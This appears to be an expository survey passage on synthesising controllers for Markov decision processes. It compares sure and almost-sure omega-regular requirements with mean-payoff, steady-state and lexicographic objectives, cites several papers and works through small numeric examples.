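A sure requirement is stricter than an almost-sure one only if chance can keep the controller from meeting it. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) gives an example in which the controller must either visit a good state infinitely often or leave for good. Waiting costs 1 per step. Trying to reach the good state costs 10 for that step and succeeds with probability 1/2. Leaving always satisfies the requirement but costs 10 per step from then on.

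If the requirement must hold with probability one, the controller can keep trying, but less and less often. With probability one, infinitely many attempts succeed, and the average cost is 1. This policy does not meet the requirement surely, because it allows a run on which every attempt fails. To meet it surely, the controller has to leave after enough failures in a row. With finite memory, it must leave after some fixed number of failures, and that many failures in a row eventually occur with probability one, so the average cost is 10.

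With unlimited memory, the controller can allow one more attempt in each round, starting with 10 in the first, and wait longer and longer between successful rounds. The probability that it ever has to leave is then at most 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + … = 1/512, so the expected average cost is below 1.02. The expected average cost can't be exactly 1, because any policy that complies on every run has a positive probability of leaving.

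| Requirement | Lowest cost with finite memory | Lowest cost with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| With probability one | 1, approached but not attained | 1, attained |
| On every run | 10 | 1, approached but not attained |

Almagor and colleagues show how to compute the best value under a sure requirement in any finite MDP, with either finite or unlimited memory. Both problems are in NP and in coNP. They take polynomial time apart from solving parity games, in which an opponent replaces chance and tries to make the run violate the requirement. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games has existed since 2017.

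Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, ask when a deterministic controller with finite memory can attain its best value exactly. They allow an opponent as well as chance. In one example, the controller may toss a coin repeatedly until it wins, but the requirement forbids tossing forever. Stopping after N failures gives a winning probability of 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, so a controller can meet any target below 1 but not 1.

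For requirements of the form "if these states recur, those must recur too", deciding whether a controller can guarantee a given probability of success is coNP-complete. Deciding whether the unknown best value is attainable is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve by calling an NP solver repeatedly, where each call may depend on earlier results. The hardness proofs rely on an opponent, which MDPs don't have, so they don't automatically apply to MDPs.

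A designer can also make the reward condition the stricter one by requiring it to hold on every run. *Window mean payoff* requires that, from every step, the average reward reaches a threshold within a fixed number of steps. If each ★ earns 1, a threshold of 0.05 with a window of 20 steps means that a ★ must occur within every 20 steps, so the gaps between ★s cannot keep growing. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the states from which a controller can meet such a condition on every run while visiting a set of target states infinitely often with probability one.

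### Learning while meeting the requirement

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) considers a controller that must meet the requirement while it is still learning the rewards and transition probabilities. The controller is given the set of possible transitions and a lower bound on their probabilities. The bound rules out arbitrarily rare transitions, which make ω-regular objectives unlearnable in general.

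Suppose first that the whole MDP is one end component and that visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the requirement. The controller explores at random, estimates the model and computes a policy with a high average reward. It then repeats a fixed cycle forever, following this policy for many steps and exploring for a few. The exploration ensures that the requirement holds with probability one. For any ε and δ, a finite-memory controller of this kind can achieve an average reward within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. With unlimited memory, the controller can keep improving its estimates while exploring a smaller and smaller share of the time, and attain the optimum with probability one.

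If the requirement must hold on every run, the controller also checks whether it has visited the necessary states recently. If too much time has passed since the last visit, it stops optimizing the reward and switches permanently to a policy that is certain to satisfy the requirement. This needs unlimited memory, as in the coin-toss example, but the average reward is still within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ.

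In some end components, a run satisfies the requirement only if it eventually stays in a smaller part. If a state that the run may visit only finitely often separates two such parts, the controller must at some point stop comparing them and settle in one. Unrepresentative samples may lead it to choose the worse one. Křetínský and colleagues prove that no controller can avoid this risk, however much memory it has. The exploration may also take a long time, since the bound on its length grows exponentially with the number of states. In an MDP with several maximal end components, the guarantee applies within the component where the run ends up, but the method doesn't determine which component to aim for.

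### Probability thresholds and steady-state constraints

A steady-state constraint sets a lower and an upper bound on the long-run share of time spent in a set of states. Such constraints are linear in the occupation measure, so they can be added to the linear programs for limit-average reward. The difficulty in multichain MDPs is again to find a policy whose long-run shares match the linear program's solution.

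Atia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting the policies. A terminal component of the MDP is a set of states that the process can never leave, whatever the controller does, and in which it can get from any state to any other. *Edge-preserving* policies use every available action in these components, and the long-run fraction of time they spend elsewhere is zero. Each component then has a single recurrent class, as in a unichain MDP, and a stationary policy can be computed in polynomial time from a linear program. An optimal policy may not exist, because even useless actions must have positive probability, and any positive probability can be made smaller. Atia and colleagues therefore also study *class-preserving* policies, which may omit actions as long as all states in the terminal components remain recurrent.

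Křetínský objects that edge-preserving policies are very restrictive. In the earlier MDP, the controller can stay in *left* or move to *right* with no way back, so only *right* is terminal. An edge-preserving policy can't spend half its time in each, but a controller that tosses a coin at the start can do so in expectation.

Křetínský instead allows all policies and places no restriction on the MDP. The task is to maximise the expected average reward, subject to steady-state constraints and a probability of at least p that the run satisfies an LTL formula. The linear program resembles the one by Brázdil and colleagues, which separates travelling from settling. Since a run can keep revisiting accepting states without lowering its average reward, the LTL requirement adds only one linear constraint, which is that runs settle in accepting maximal end components of the product with probability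 at least p.

Suppose that in the two-state example each ★ step gives reward 1, and ◇□¬★ must hold with probability at least 0.9. The controller achieves the best value, 0.1 · 1/2 = 0.05, by following "always a" in 10% of runs and "always b" in the rest. By the 0–1 argument, a stationary policy on the original MDP must use q = 0, so its value is 0.

Solving the program takes time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton. A policy may need unlimited memory to meet all the constraints exactly. If the policy is allowed to miss the steady-state bounds and the reward threshold by a small ε each, finite memory is enough, and a finite-memory policy can still be found in polynomial time. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) is a software tool for problems that combine these three types of constraint. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) uses an integer linear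 program to find deterministic policies, and integer linear programming is NP-hard in general.

### Requirement first, reward second

A designer who does not know what probability of success is achievable may not want to fix p in advance. A lexicographic preference instead ranks policies by their probability of meeting the requirement and uses the reward only to break ties.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) builds this ordering into a reward machine by marking some transitions as accepting. The controller first maximises the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then the discounted reward. In the paper's example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each round. A dangling wire blocks the way between two rooms. The robot can retrace its steps to avoid the wire, or try to repair it, which destroys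 the robot with probability 1/5.

A safe round has six legs between neighbouring rooms, and a round after the repair has four. If every leg takes equally long, a robot that attempts the repair earns 0.8 · 6/4 = 1.2 times as much on average in the long run, so a reward for each round favours the risky repair. The ω-regular reward machine requires the robot to complete rounds forever with the highest possible probability, which rules out the repair. The reward then affects only the choice among safe patrols.

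Hahn and colleagues give a learning algorithm that finds policies within ε of the best reward without estimating the transition probabilities. They also show that the problem is tractable when the model is known. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) translates several ω-regular objectives, with lexicographic and weighted preferences among them, into a single reward.

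However, a lexicographic preference can be too rigid. It ranks a policy with a success probability of 0.901 above one with 0.900, even if the second policy earns twice the reward. A constraint with p = 0.9 would let the designer choose the second policy.

### Requirements that a finite run can settle

A run that satisfies a co-safe LTL formula, such as "visit A, then B", does so within finitely many steps, whatever happens afterwards. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) uses such formulas for both the objective and the constraint, and makes no assumption about the structure of the MDP. It shows that an optimal controller needs only three modes. The controller starts with a randomised policy that balances the two formulas. Once the run has satisfied one, the controller switches to a deterministic policy that pursues only the other.

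In their example, half the runs start in a state where the controller can satisfy both formulas, provided it remembers whether it has already satisfied the constraint before it leaves for the objective. In the other half, it has to choose between them. To satisfy the constraint with probability 0.9, it chooses the objective in 20% of the second group, so it satisfies the objective with overall probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. All three modes are stationary on the product of the MDP with the two automata, and a linear program finds the balancing policy. Xuan and Wang note that the method does not carry over directly to full LTL. No finite step settles a formula such as □◇★, so the controller can never safely switch.
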